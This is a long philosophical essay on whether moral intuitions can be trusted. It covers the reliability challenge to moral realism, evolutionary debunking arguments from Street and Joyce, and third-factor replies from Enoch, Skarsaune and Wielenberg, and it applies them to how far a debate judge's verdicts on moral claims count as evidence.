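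Moral verdicts are closer to the village case, since nobody has compared them with the moral facts. As Baras says, realists believe that moral beliefs correlate with moral facts because their theory commits them to it, not because anyone has observed it. A realist can fairly reply that we are surer that torture for fun is wrong than we are of any principle about explanation. But two capable debaters would probably end up disputing a claim that people are less sure of.

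### Dogramaci's comparison with induction

Dogramaci questions whether the demand is fair. He considers the principle that a way of forming beliefs is rational only if we have no overall reason to think that its reliability lacks an adequate explanation. "My upbringing made me believe these things, and they are true" would be too easy an explanation to count as adequate. On behalf of the realist's critics, Dogramaci proposes a rule that excludes such explanations as trivial. Roughly, an explanation is trivial if it uses the method in question to supply premises that by themselves entail most of what the method leads us to believe.

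Suppose we explain our moral reliability by saying that our ancestors' moral outlook helped them survive, and that a moral outlook that helps people survive is mostly true. To support the second claim, we would have to say that a morality favouring life and health is mostly correct. That already entails most of what people believe about morality, so the rule excludes this explanation.

Dogramaci argues that the rule also excludes any similar explanation of the reliability of induction, which means drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Our ancestors' predictions helped them survive, and could hardly have done so unless most of those predictions were right. To conclude that our own predictions are reliable, we also have to assume that nature will carry on as before. That assumption entails that most of our inductive inferences are good, so it is trivial in the same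 way. Since giving up induction would be absurd, Dogramaci concludes that either the demand for an explanation is mistaken, or the rule is, or the claim linking survival with moral truth needs no further support.

Dogramaci suggests that opponents reply that we may simply assume our ancestors' success at prediction carries over to us, but not that a useful morality is a true one. He doesn't find this reply plausible enough to overturn moral realism. The difference between prediction and morality still matters for debate, because judges who all expect the sun to rise tomorrow may disagree about whether distance matters morally. If Dogramaci's argument works, each judge can rationally keep their moral beliefs, but nobody else can use the argument to decide which judge to trust.

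### Is explaining the belief enough?

Baras argues that the demand is surprisingly easy to meet. He says that when two coins match, we want an explanation that makes the match highly probable. Let B be the fact that someone holds a belief, T the fact that the belief is true, and E an explanation of why they hold it. For most beliefs, E can make B probable without making T probable. Wishful thinking, for example, might explain why an author expects to win a prize, but it doesn't make the author more likely to win.

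Baras then assumes, as most realists do, that basic moral truths are necessary, meaning that they could not have been otherwise. If the belief is true, T has a probability of 1, and so:

P(B and T | E) = P(B | E)

Whatever makes the belief probable makes it equally probable that we have a true belief. Baras compares this to learning that one of two coins that keep matching has heads on both sides. We then only need to explain why the other coin kept landing heads, and learning that it was heavily weighted would be enough. Similarly, a realist could let scientists explain our basic moral beliefs, and the match would need no further explanation.

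Schechter raised a difficulty for this kind of reply. Suppose a prime number of people took the New York subway on every day in March. We could explain why each person did or didn't travel, and it would follow that the numbers were prime, but we would still find the pattern mysterious. Baras answers that a long list of separate reasons leaves the whole pattern very improbable, so it isn't the kind of explanation he has in mind.

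The larger problem is that the calculation assumes the belief is true. Suppose a judge's upbringing made the judge 95% likely to believe that distance doesn't matter in itself. The judge had a 95% chance of getting the question right if that belief is true, but at most a 5% chance if it is false. The upbringing is the same in both cases, so we can't tell which figure applies until we know whether distance matters in itself. A judge whose upbringing favored the opposite belief just as strongly could do the same calculation and also arrive at 95%.

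Baras's strongest suspicion about the argument is that the realist may be begging the question by assuming that the beliefs are true. He also worries that if people's moral beliefs vary widely, there may be no explanation that makes anyone's particular set of beliefs highly probable.

### Lutz's return to knowledge

Lutz thinks philosophers were wrong to follow Field instead of Benacerraf. In his view, Field's argument is about what realism can explain, not specifically about knowledge. Realists can answer it by proposing laws by which natural facts determine moral facts. Natural facts could then explain both the moral facts and our moral beliefs. Lutz prefers to repair Benacerraf's condition on knowledge.

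In his example, a stage hypnotist has primed Connie to believe, whenever she hears a bell, that methane is a compound of carbon and hydrogen. The hypnotist picked the claim at random. Methane couldn't have been made of anything else, so the bell will never lead Connie to a false belief. Still, she doesn't seem to know what methane is made of, because the facts about methane have nothing to do with why she holds this belief.

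Lutz concludes that we can know something without inferring it only if the fact directly explains the experiences or other mental states on which we base the belief. On this view, we can still know about tomorrow's newspaper, because we infer it from what we know about today. We can also know how our concepts are related, since those relations are part of our thinking. But we cannot know an inert moral fact by intuition, which is how a judge would have to know a moral leaf claim.

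Schechter replies that realists could accept lacking moral knowledge in the strict sense, as long as their moral beliefs were true and justified. He also denies that learning that a belief falls short of knowledge always removes its justification. A student whose eminent professor wrongly teaches that knowledge requires certainty has good reason to think she doesn't know where her car is, but she may still know.

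Schechter's reply carries over to debate up to a point, because a verdict can be evidence even if the judge doesn't know the answer. But Lutz has another principle about evidence. Roughly, evidence stops supporting a claim once we have a complete explanation of the evidence from which we can't infer the claim, even with independent background information. Suppose a judge's upbringing fully explains the judge's intuition that distance doesn't matter. Unless we can infer from the facts about the upbringing that distance doesn't matter, the intuition no longer supports that claim. A realist might say that the upbringing taught sympathy, and that sympathy is a good guide to what matters. But the claim that sympathy is a good guide is another moral claim, and it helps only if we have grounds for it that don't come from the same intuition. This principle is a more serious objection to the evidential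 reading than the condition on knowledge is.

### Proof checkers and leaf claims

A proof checker is a program that checks that every line of a formal proof is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by the permitted rules. If the proof passes, we know that the theorem follows from the axioms. The program doesn't test whether the axioms are true.

Debate has a similar limit, because the judge has to settle the leaf claim unaided. Field's question applies to the axioms of mathematics as well as to moral leaf claims. Schechter takes some comfort from this. The challenge can probably be answered, because it would be implausible to give up realism about mathematics, logic and everything else that faces a similar one. Clarke-Doane, in *Ethics and Mathematics*, finds it plausible that the challenge is as strong for mathematics as for morality, but says that this depends on views about mathematics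 that many philosophers doubt. An answer for mathematics might not work for ethics, and Balaguer's doesn't.

Debate also differs from mathematics in some ways that make debate look worse. Mathematicians write their axioms down in advance, so anyone can see what a theorem depends on. A judge's moral assumptions become visible only when the debaters happen to dispute them, and another judge may have different ones. The steps in a debate are also less secure. A proof checker applies exact rules to exact symbols, but a word like "matters" can change its meaning between speeches without the judge noticing.

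Theorems are also useful even if we never settle whether the axioms are true. Geometers can work out what follows from Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and what follows from denying it, and an engineer can measure which geometry fits the job. A donor might learn that if distance doesn't matter morally, distant strangers have an equal claim to help. But the donor still has to decide whether distance matters, and has nothing to measure that would settle it.

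## What evolution implies about the judge's intuitions

The reliability challenge doesn't depend on any particular account of where moral beliefs come from. Evolutionary biology offers a partial account, which implies that people would hold many of their moral beliefs whether or not those beliefs were true. If that is right, we have a reason to doubt a judge's intuitions about leaf claims, in addition to lacking an explanation of why they would be reliable.

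### Street's dilemma

The best-known argument of this kind is in Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against moral realism and, more broadly, against any view on which some facts about what is good, or what we have reason to do, hold independently of all our attitudes.

Street starts from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. A creature that took danger to its life as a reason to go ahead would run off cliffs and leave fewer descendants than creatures that looked after themselves and their young. So we should expect people to value survival, favour relatives, return favours and shun those who harm them, and these are among the most widespread values across cultures. Street's examples include the judgement that we have greater obligations to help our own children than to help complete strangers.

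She thinks our ancestors inherited simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, rather than complete judgements such as "one ought to help those who help you". Chimpanzees seem to have similar tendencies, since they are inclined to help others who have groomed them or shared food. Reflective judgement came much later and built on these tendencies. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, our considered moral views would probably be different too.

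A realist then has to say how selection is related to the evaluative truths:

1. Selection has greatly influenced the content of our evaluative judgements.
2. If realism is true, selection either had no relation to the evaluative truths or had some relation to them.
3. If it had no relation to them, most of our evaluative judgements are probably off track.
4. If it had some relation to them, the realist must say that selection favoured ancestors who grasped those truths.
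5. That is a poor scientific explanation of our judgements.
6. So the realist must accept either scepticism or a poor scientific explanation.

To support premise 3, Street compares us to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. Street argues that reflection can't correct the course, because we can only test some evaluative judgements against others, which have the same origins.

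### Tracking truths or linking responses

Premise 5 compares two hypotheses. On the tracking account, making certain judgements helped our ancestors reproduce because those judgements were true. On the adaptive link account, the judgements helped because they led our ancestors to respond to their circumstances in useful ways, whether or not they were true. Street compares these judgements to the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. The judgement that we should help those who help us similarly links being helped with helping in return.

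Street prefers the adaptive link account because it is simpler, clearer and more informative. It is simpler because it explains our judgements without mentioning evaluative truths. It is clearer because we can see how the behaviour those judgements prompted helped our ancestors. Noticing a fire or a predator is useful because either can injure or kill us, but nobody can physically run into an evaluative truth of the kind many realists believe in. Knowing more truths is also not always useful. Most animals would gain nothing from detecting electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, and the ability would use energy.

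Three examples show why Street finds it more informative:

| What needs explaining | Tracking account | Adaptive link account |
|---|---|---|
| Most people put their own children before strangers | They really do have special obligations to their children | Parents who did so left more descendants |
| People tend to favour their own group over outsiders | No good explanation, if being an outsider is no reason for worse treatment | People who did so mostly helped relatives and those likely to return the favour |
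| People don't think that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it | It isn't a reason | Screaming at purple things would have been useless or harmful |

If moral facts have no effects, they cannot have helped anyone survive, so the tracking account is false as Street states it. Only realists who think that moral facts have effects can defend it.

Realists may have another way to accept a relation between selection and moral truth. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout, points out that Street uses "tracking" both for the claim that selection moved our judgements towards the truth and for the narrower claim that it did so because true judgements helped our ancestors reproduce. A realist could accept the first claim and reject the second by appealing to a third factor that made certain judgements both useful and true.

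### Joyce's pill

Richard Joyce begins his argument in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) with a thought experiment, which Sinclair quotes in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. Joyce imagines that you believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo and then discover that someone once slipped you a pill that causes this belief. A different pill would have made you believe that he won. Joyce says this discovery puts your belief on "the dubious list", though it doesn't show that the belief is false.

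Discovering that you took the pill gives you an undercutting defeater for your belief that Napoleon lost. It shows that your confidence is no sign of what happened, because the pill would have made you just as sure he lost if he had won. Unlike a newly found record of a French victory, the discovery isn't evidence that he won. You should therefore suspend judgement until you can check a history book.

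Independent confirmation of moral beliefs is hard to find. Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, agrees that such confirmation can restore a belief's justification, but finds it plausible that we can confirm moral beliefs only by relying on other moral beliefs. A debate verdict doesn't independently confirm a moral belief if the judge reached the verdict by relying on an intuition with the same evolutionary origin as that belief.

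Joyce holds that selection gave people the capacity for moral judgement because it promoted cooperation, and that this explanation does not assume that any moral judgement is true. Culture and upbringing also affect which judgements people make. To allow for this, Joyce imagines a second pill, which makes people form beliefs about Napoleon, but random triggers in their surroundings determine which ones. Those beliefs would be dubious too. The comparison with morality works only if culture and upbringing are no more connected to moral truth than selection is.

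Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, describes an alien species whose members feel obliged to stay out of certain forests. When explorers from Earth ask why, the aliens say the forests are obviously forbidden. The explorers work out that the ground there once held radioactive thorium, which damaged the aliens' reproductive cells, so selection favoured an innate aversion to those places. The thorium has since decayed into lead. Koon thinks that once the aliens learn this, they can't rationally go on believing that the forests are forbidden, at least if they take the prohibition to be a mind-independent fact. Before the explorers arrived, two capable AI systems could have debated the exact limits of the prohibition very well, and every leaf claim might have seemed obvious to an alien judge.

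### Rejecting realism or suspending belief

Street and Joyce roughly agree that if moral truth is independent of our attitudes, the evolutionary story leaves our moral beliefs unjustified. Street thinks it far-fetched that most of our evaluative judgements are off track, so she rejects realism and holds that evaluative truth depends on our attitudes. As an example, she offers the view that evaluative truth consists of whatever judgements would survive being tested against one another. On her view, our starting attitudes overlap with the truth because the truth depends on attitudes that selection helped to give us.

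Joyce thinks moral requirements would have to bind people whatever their attitudes, and that truths that depended on attitudes couldn't do this. He therefore keeps the assumption that moral truth is mind-independent and concludes that we have no grounds for our moral beliefs one way or the other. Sinclair sees a possible stalemate, since it isn't clear whether we should be more reluctant to give up the independence of moral truth or the idea that some moral beliefs are justified. According to *Applications in Metaethics*, Street's argument alone supports only the conclusion that either antirealism or scepticism is true.

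If Street is right, a verdict could still be evidence of what the judge would accept after reflection, which is close to the target Irving and Askell proposed. Judges with different attitudes might then each be right about their own reasons. If Joyce is right, the verdict is evidence about the judge but gives us no reason to accept the winning answer.

### What evolution adds

The evolutionary argument goes further than Field's example of the village in Nepal because it includes an account of where the beliefs came from. Shafer-Landau gives the example of a man who says that the oceans contain exactly 5,422,000,000,000 fish. When we learn that he assumed the number was the same as the US trade deficit, we can dismiss his estimate even though we don't know the true number.

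Evolution also makes agreement weaker evidence of moral truth. Realists have often cited the wide consensus on basic moral claims as evidence that people are responding to the same truths. But if selection gave most people similar inclinations, they would agree even if they weren't responding to those truths. Suppose 80% of judges would side with the neighbour whether or not the neighbour's suffering mattered more. If we start out undecided, we should remain undecided after one such judge sides with the neighbour, or after 80 out of 100 do.

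Street's argument doesn't need evolution in particular. She says the problem is "not distinctly Darwinian, but much larger", because any good explanation of our values that leaves out evaluative truths would raise it. She also imagines an alien investigator who reaches her conclusion by the same reasoning. *Applications in Metaethics* points out that this alien might not have evolved, and could even have popped into existence five minutes ago. *Old Wine in New Bottles* (Klenk 2017) discusses Street's argument together with the Benacerraf–Field challenge. Even if selection had little influence on morality, realists would still have to explain why culture and upbringing led people towards moral truths.

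### How good is the evidence?

Street says her argument is conditional on the evolutionary facts being roughly as she speculates. Much depends on whether selection gave us only the capacity to make moral judgements or also inclined us towards particular ones. Sinclair attributes the first hypothesis to Joyce and the second to Street, and notes that neither fully explains people's moral judgements.

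Evidence that we evolved the capacity for moral judgment doesn't by itself threaten anyone's moral beliefs. As Shafer-Landau observes, chemists also depend on evolved brains, but selection didn't incline them towards one theory of chemistry over another. The argument therefore requires evidence that selection influenced which moral beliefs we hold. Street's evidence is that widespread values are mostly ones that would have helped our ancestors reproduce, and that other animals show similar tendencies.

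Shafer-Landau calls the evolutionary account "in many ways a just-so story". We infer a prehistoric cause for people's present beliefs from the fact that those beliefs would have been useful. Street grants that the claims about chimpanzees need more testing. She also thinks selection probably favoured flexibility above all, with strong predispositions only on core matters such as survival, offspring and reciprocity. Koon notes that some philosophers and cognitive scientists doubt that humans have an innate moral sense, although he thinks the argument can succeed without one.

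The adaptive link account also has gaps. It assumes that judgements motivate people, but *Applications in Metaethics* doubts that every judgement does. The judgement that an act is permitted but not required, for example, has no obvious effect on behaviour. We might also ask why our ancestors evolved to make judgements at all, when urges alone could have produced the same behaviour. Street suggests that judgements allow more flexible responses than reflexes do. The evidence for an adaptive link seems better for attitudes to one's children than for abstract moral principles.

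Joyce's argument needs some reason to think that selection produced all our moral beliefs. It isn't enough that we can't rule this out. Shafer-Landau argues that we can't rule out manipulative neuroscientists as the source of our other beliefs either. If a mere possibility were enough, we would have to suspend judgement about nearly everything.

### Artiga's defence of tracking

In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that philosophers have dismissed the tracking account too quickly. In his view, simplicity is irrelevant because Street grants for the sake of argument that there are moral facts. He also regards the doubt about how moral facts could affect anything as an old objection to realism, and thinks evolution adds nothing to it. If we already doubt that angels exist because we can't see how they could affect anything, it adds little to say that our beliefs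 about angels can't track them.

Artiga's most interesting reply compares moral judgements to the system crickets use to escape predators. Fine hairs at the back of a cricket's body detect moving air, which often means that a predator is coming, and the nerves connected to them make the cricket flee. Selection preserved this system because the signals were often accurate and the cricket acted on them. Neither would have helped much without the other. Similarly, moral judgements might have helped our ancestors both by being true and by leading to useful behaviour, in which case Street's two accounts are compatible.

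Artiga says this shows only that the objections to the tracking account fail, not that the account is true. The cricket example does show that a useful response can depend on an accurate signal. But that signal comes from air the predator moves, and a causally inert moral fact can't produce a signal.

He also describes a model from the philosopher Fred Dretske in which a nerve signal already correlates with some condition and happens to trigger a movement that is useful in that condition. Accuracy plays no part in the original selection, but once selection preserves the arrangement, the signal comes to represent the condition. The model could apply to moral judgements, but only if some state of our ancestors' brains already correlated with the moral facts, and the realist has to explain that correlation.

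### Would the argument debunk too much?

Human eyesight evolved too, and few people want to conclude that they can't trust their eyes. Street replies that the best explanation of why it helped to believe in predators involves actual predators. Shafer-Landau objects that we know about predators only by relying on perception. If we must set aside all moral beliefs before checking whether our moral faculties are reliable, we would also have to set aside all perceptual beliefs before checking perception. Then we probably couldn't confirm that either was reliable.

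*Applications in Metaethics* quotes Street's later answer, which compares two arguments for trusting perception. In the first, I see six chairs, a laptop and a table, note that evolution gave me the capacity to see them, and conclude that this capacity is reliable. In the second, I reason that creatures can bump into, eat or be eaten by objects of this size, so those that detected such objects accurately tended to leave more descendants. Street thinks that only the second argument gives me a reason to trust perception, and that realists' explanations of moral knowledge are like the first. The handout replies that the second is no better. If a book of unknown origin describes a lost period of history, a chapter saying that people carefully checked such books for accuracy gives us no reason to trust it.

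The book is a fair comparison for someone who doubts perception altogether. But if we take our perceptual beliefs at face value, they lead to a detailed account of how objects cause those beliefs. We get no such account from our moral beliefs if we also assume that moral facts cause nothing.

Some evolutionary arguments undermine themselves. Bagwell argues in *Eliminativism and Evolutionary Debunking* that philosophers can't use evolution to debunk belief in ordinary objects, because evolutionary biology depends on such beliefs. Street's and Joyce's arguments avoid this problem, since biology doesn't depend on beliefs about right and wrong.

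Philosophy is a harder case. Shafer-Landau points out that our best empirical account of where our philosophical abilities come from doesn't imply that they are reliable. If that were enough to discredit them, it would discredit the philosophical premises in the arguments against moral realism too. The critics could instead say that we should distrust an intuition only when there is good evidence that selection favoured it for reasons unrelated to its truth. This narrower principle would spare most of philosophy, but it would also spare any moral intuition for which we lack such evidence.

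### Kin, neighbours and strangers

In the debate about the stranger and the neighbour, Bob's case depends on an intuition that we would expect natural selection to produce. In a small ancestral group, a neighbour was often a relative or someone who could return a favour. If the judge decides that the neighbour's suffering matters more because of such ties, the verdict is suspect. Bob may still be right, since parents may have special obligations to their children even though selection would have led them to think so anyway, and the same could be true of neighbours. But the judge's intuition gives us little reason to think Bob is right.

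Alice's side looks better at first. Shafer-Landau lists impartial benevolence and concern for distant peoples among the moral beliefs that appear "anything but adaptive". Our ancestors couldn't help anyone ten thousand miles away, so selection can hardly have favoured a view about whether they should. A critic could reply that selection favoured sympathy within small groups, and that people later extended it to strangers. Shafer-Landau grants that indirect explanations like this may be plausible, but says critics are very far from supplying one for every such belief. He adds that if they insist there must always be one, their theory risks becoming untestable.

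However, Alice needs to claim both that suffering is bad and that a neighbour's suffering is no worse than a stranger's. Selection predicts the first belief at least as strongly as it predicts a preference for kin. As Street says, a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would leave few descendants. Similarly, Singer doubted that the intuition that killing a person is bad comes from our evolutionary past, and Shafer-Landau replies that an aversion to death is clearly adaptive.

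The second claim might come from a general ability to reason, which evolved for other purposes. Street considers a similar suggestion, that our grasp of evaluative truths, like our ability to do astrophysics, is a by-product of some other capacity. She replies that grasping such truths would take a specialised ability, and that it would be an extraordinary fluke if one arose by accident. A realist could say that impartiality takes only ordinary consistency, which is useful for many other things. But consistency requires only that we treat like cases alike. It doesn't determine whether the neighbour's case and the stranger's are alike, which is what Alice and Bob disagree about.

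So evolution may give us less reason to doubt the intuition that the stranger's suffering matters just as much, since there is less evidence that selection favoured it. But a judge might have learned it from a parent, a religion or Singer's essay, and we would then have to ask what connected that source with the moral facts.

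## Explaining the match through a third factor

Barometers tend to fall before storms because a drop in air pressure causes both. Realists who accept that moral facts have no effects can hope to explain the match between moral beliefs and moral facts similarly, by a third factor that accounts for both. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch proposes such an explanation, based on evolution. He calls it a pre-established harmony, Leibniz's phrase for things that correspond without affecting one another.

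These replies accept much of Street's evolutionary story. Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, points out that the argument needs to show both that selection favoured beliefs for their usefulness, not their truth, and that the useful beliefs differ from the true ones. A realist with a third factor grants the point about usefulness but says that the useful beliefs and the true ones largely coincide. Moon, in *Debunking Morality*, describes the general form of the reply, which is roughly this:

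1. A certain moral claim, M, is true.
2. If M is true, the process that shaped people's moral beliefs probably made many of them true.
3. So people's moral beliefs are probably reliable to some degree.

Enoch, Knut Skarsaune and Erik Wielenberg each start from a different M.

### Enoch on survival

Enoch assumes that survival, or reproductive success, is at least somewhat good. The rest of his argument goes like this:

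1. Natural selection inclined people towards beliefs that helped them survive and reproduce.
2. Such beliefs tend to recommend things that promote survival.
3. Since survival is somewhat good, these beliefs tend to recommend things that are somewhat good.
4. So people's moral beliefs are at least somewhat in line with the moral truth.

Take a mother who believes that she ought to feed her baby. Because food keeps babies alive, those whose parents had this belief were more likely to survive and pass on the tendency to form it, which helps explain why she has it. If survival is good, the same fact about food also helps explain why she really ought to feed her baby. This fact has the same role as the falling air pressure, and the moral truth doesn't have to affect anyone.

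The assumption is modest because it requires only that survival be mostly better than the alternative. Survival doesn't have to be the only good thing or outweigh the others. Enoch also thinks people's moral beliefs match the truth only roughly, so a rough explanation is enough. But a rough match is weaker evidence.

### Skarsaune on pleasure and pain

In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune starts from the claim that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for the person who feels it. Selection favoured individuals who enjoyed nourishing food, sex, social standing and their children's welfare, because they pursued these things harder. People also tend to judge that what they enjoy is good. If pleasure is usually good, most of the judgements people came to make this way are true.

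On this account, pleasure is good independently of selection, and eating is good because selection made it pleasant. If we had evolved to enjoy grass, eating grass would have been good for us and we would have judged it so. The match would therefore have held under a very different evolutionary history.

Skarsaune argues that the reliability challenge doesn't undermine realism, whether or not pleasure is good and pain is bad. If they are, selection pushed many of our evaluative beliefs towards the truth. If they are not, we are wrong to think that we have a reason to take aspirin for a headache, or that root-canal surgery is better with an anaesthetic, and wrong about many similar things. Most of our evaluative beliefs may well be false then, and it is no objection to realism that it implies this.

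Street had anticipated an appeal to pain, and argued that a sensation is a pain only if the creature having it unreflectively takes it as a reason to make it stop, so the badness of pain depends on an attitude. Skarsaune replies that she confuses disliking a sensation with believing that it is bad. An animal without concepts can dislike a sensation even though it can't believe anything about reasons. Realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit hold only that the badness of pain is independent of what people believe about it. This seems right, since realists never meant that the badness of suffering was independent of whether anyone suffers.

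Selection also influenced people in ways that have little to do with pleasure and pain. Skarsaune finds three examples in Street's paper: repaying good with good and ill with ill, admiring altruism, and treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. He grants that such influences may have led people away from the truth, but he thinks they are weaker because people can reject them. Christian ethics rejects repaying ill with ill, Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism, and most people Skarsaune knows reject treating outsiders worse. But people can reject a tendency in principle and still act on it, as the employers in the résumé experiment may have done. A judge who disowns favouritism could still be too easily convinced by a case for favouring insiders.

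### Wielenberg on rights

Wielenberg's third factor is a set of mental capacities, including reason. Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* quotes him as finding "wide agreement" that certain cognitive faculties guarantee rights, if there are any rights. In outline, his argument is:

1. Any creature with certain advanced mental capacities has rights.
2. Selection gave humans these capacities because they were useful.
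3. A creature needs these capacities to have the concept of a right, and so to believe that it has rights.
4. So any creature that believes it has rights does have them.

If this works, people can't be wrong when they believe they have rights. But it doesn't follow that they are good at telling what has rights and what doesn't. A smoke alarm that never stops ringing is right every time in a burning building, even though it isn't detecting the fire. Someone whose capacities guarantee that they have rights might still falsely believe that a river has rights, or be wrong about which rights people have.

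### Assuming what is in doubt

All three replies rely on a moral claim, which is the kind of claim the evolutionary argument was supposed to make us doubt. Selection would have led people to value survival, avoid pain and insist on their own importance whether or not they were right to. Vavova compares people who answer the argument by relying on their moral beliefs to a patient who is told by an optometrist that they are probably colour-blind and replies that they can sometimes just tell which colours they are seeing. To check their colour vision, the patient needs something like a set of labelled colour cards.

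Wielenberg answers that his opponents want to show that people would lack moral knowledge even if there were moral truths, so he may assume that there are some. Vavova replies that assuming there are moral truths is different from assuming which moral claims are true, and that Wielenberg does both.

In *Can Theists Avoid Epistemological Objections to Moral (and Normative) Realism?*, Morton considers a rule that would exclude all three replies. Under this rule, no answer to the challenge may use a substantive moral premise to explain why we have moral knowledge. Without such a rule, he says, the challenge is incredibly easy to answer. He compares breaking it to telling a friend not to eat meat because it harms animals, while admitting that you don't know whether it harms them. Morton defends the rule but in the end only assumes it for the sake of argument.

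Moon states the disagreement in terms of probability. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose moral beliefs have a 90% chance of being generally reliable if survival is good and a 10% chance if it isn't. Someone certain that survival is good should then be 90% confident that moral beliefs are reliable. Someone who thinks morality could have been about almost anything, and gives only a 10% chance that survival is good, should be 18% confident (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). Both can accept Enoch's whole account of how selection works. They disagree about how sure they may be of his premise that survival is good, and his explanation doesn't make that premise any more certain.

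### Reasons to think we are wrong

Realists can reply, as Shafer-Landau did about perception, that every faculty would fail this test. Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* points out that we can check our eyes against our ears, but we can't check all our senses at once. Klenk's *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* (2017) notes that someone who doubts their mathematics can only test it by doing more mathematics. So if it is unreasonable to trust a faculty until we have independent evidence that it is reliable, we can't trust anything, and morality faces no special problem.

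Vavova therefore distinguishes between two principles that a critic of realism might use:

- If you have no good independent reason to think that a belief is true, you can't rationally keep it.
- If you have good independent reason to think that a belief is mistaken, you can't rationally keep it.

She compares the two principles to treating beliefs as guilty until proven innocent and as innocent until proven guilty. She rejects the first because it leads to doubt about everything. She accepts the second, which is why we should listen to the optometrist, who has test results, but not to a sceptic who merely says that our senses might be deceiving us.

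Critics of realism would then have to show that our moral beliefs are probably mistaken, and Vavova thinks they can't do this while also asking us to set all those beliefs aside. They need to say that useful moral beliefs differ from true ones. They might say, for example, that selection favoured distrust of people who look different, although racial discrimination is wrong. But "racial discrimination is wrong" is itself a moral belief, and if critics may use it, realists may use "pain is bad". If neither side may use any moral belief, then for all anyone knows morality is about exactly what selection favoured, and the critics haven't shown that we are probably mistaken.

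This is a good answer to someone who claims that most moral beliefs are false, but it is less convincing against an undercutting defeater such as Joyce's pill. A realist who says moral facts are causally inert already grants, without relying on any moral claim, that those facts didn't influence what people believe. A third factor could still make the beliefs match the facts, but we want some reason to think it does.

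Vavova's principle has the same limit as Dogramaci's comparison with induction. It may entitle judges who disagree about distance to keep their beliefs, but no one else can use it to decide which verdict to trust.

### Moon's pill and Klenk's reply

Moon asks when we may rely on a belief that the challenge threatens. He borrows an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in which a pill called XX destroys the reliability of 95% of the people who take it. Suppose you take one, and two hours later a scientist tells you that you are among the 5% who are immune. This doesn't help, since the pill may have ruined your ability to understand her or to judge whether to trust her. But if she told you before you took the pill, Moon thinks you never acquire a reason to doubt yourself. He calls your belief that you are immune a "defeater-deflector", because it stops the doubt from arising. If you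 learned of your immunity only afterwards, the belief would have to be a "defeater-defeater", which removes a doubt you already have, but that doubt would undermine the belief too.

On this view, realists go wrong if they concede that evolution has undermined their moral beliefs and then use one of those beliefs to restore the rest. They should say that their belief in the value of survival was never undermined and kept the doubt from arising. Moon adds that some circular reasoning must be harmless, since nobody can conclude that their faculties are reliable without using them. He doesn't know whether realists are in the same position as the person who learned in time that they were immune.

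Klenk argues that they aren't. He also doubts that the early warning helps even in Moon's own example. Suppose Anton and Bert have both taken the pill. Anton is immune and remembers a scientist telling him so the week before. Bert isn't immune, but the pill has given him an equally vivid false memory of the same conversation. Neither can tell by introspection which of them he is. Klenk concludes that Anton's memory can protect him only on an externalist view of defeaters, where what matters is whether he really is immune, not what he can find out by examining his own mind.

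Even on that view, Klenk thinks that the comparison fails for morality:

- The scientist hadn't taken the pill, but every moral expert has a moral sense of the kind in question.
- You took the pill at a particular time, so you could learn something useful beforehand. There was no such time before evolution influenced people's moral sense.
- Someone whose pill affects only colour vision can still trust a memory of being told that they are immune. Realists would likewise need a source of information that doesn't depend on moral judgement but shows whether moral judgement is reliable.

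Klenk considers whether evolutionary biology could be such a source, but rejects the idea because a moral belief can be useful whether or not it is true. Street rejected the tracking account for much the same reason.

Klenk assumes throughout that evolution threatens our moral beliefs unless realists can deflect the threat. Someone who agrees with Vavova will reject that assumption, and then realists do not need a deflector.

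### The hive-bees' defence

We can test third-factor replies by asking whether people with bizarre values could give the same replies. Vavova quotes Darwin's speculation that if humans had evolved under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

A philosopher among these bee-people could argue that killing one's brothers is a duty, that selection led her people to believe this because the belief helped their hives, and that her people are therefore reliable about this duty. We would say her first premise is false, and we would be right if our own moral beliefs are true, but she would say the same about our premise. An externalist can accept this, because on that view a defence can succeed even if it works only for those who start from the truth. Such a defence still wouldn't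 help an outsider who doesn't know who started from the truth.

Enoch's version faces a more awkward problem, because the bee-people don't need a bizarre premise to use it. They can agree with him that survival and reproductive success are somewhat good. They can then argue that because selection shaped their beliefs towards that end, those beliefs, including the belief that they should kill their brothers, are somewhat in line with the moral truth. Enoch could answer that this belief is partly right, since the survival of the hive is worth something, but leaves out what the brothers are owed. That answer is reasonable, but human beliefs could also be right about the value of survival and leave out something just as important.

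A parallel defence based on Skarsaune's premise is harder to give. We would have to describe creatures who feel pain and for whom it usually isn't bad, and a sensation they were happy to have would hardly be a pain. For a related reason, Vavova suggests that realists would do best to start from the badness of pain. She is sympathetic to Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's view that some basic moral claims are part of what we mean by morality. If they are right, anyone who denied that pain was bad would be talking about something other than morality. But fewer moral conclusions follow from such a safe premise. The bee-people could agree that dying hurts their brothers and is bad for them, and still think they have a duty to kill them.

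The bee philosopher can also easily copy Skarsaune's argument that realism survives Darwinism whether or not our moral beliefs are mostly true. She can say that if killing brothers is a duty, her people's beliefs about duty are mostly true, and if it isn't, many of them are false. Both statements may be true, but they don't tell her which situation she is in. Skarsaune doesn't need to know which situation we are in, because he wants only to show that Darwinism doesn't refute realism.

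### The coincidence that remains

Enoch's explanation replaces many coincidences between particular beliefs and particular moral truths with a single one, that what selection favours happens to be good, which may itself need explaining. Similarly, if two students give the same forty correct answers in an exam because they used the same textbook, we no longer need forty explanations, but we may still ask why the textbook was right.

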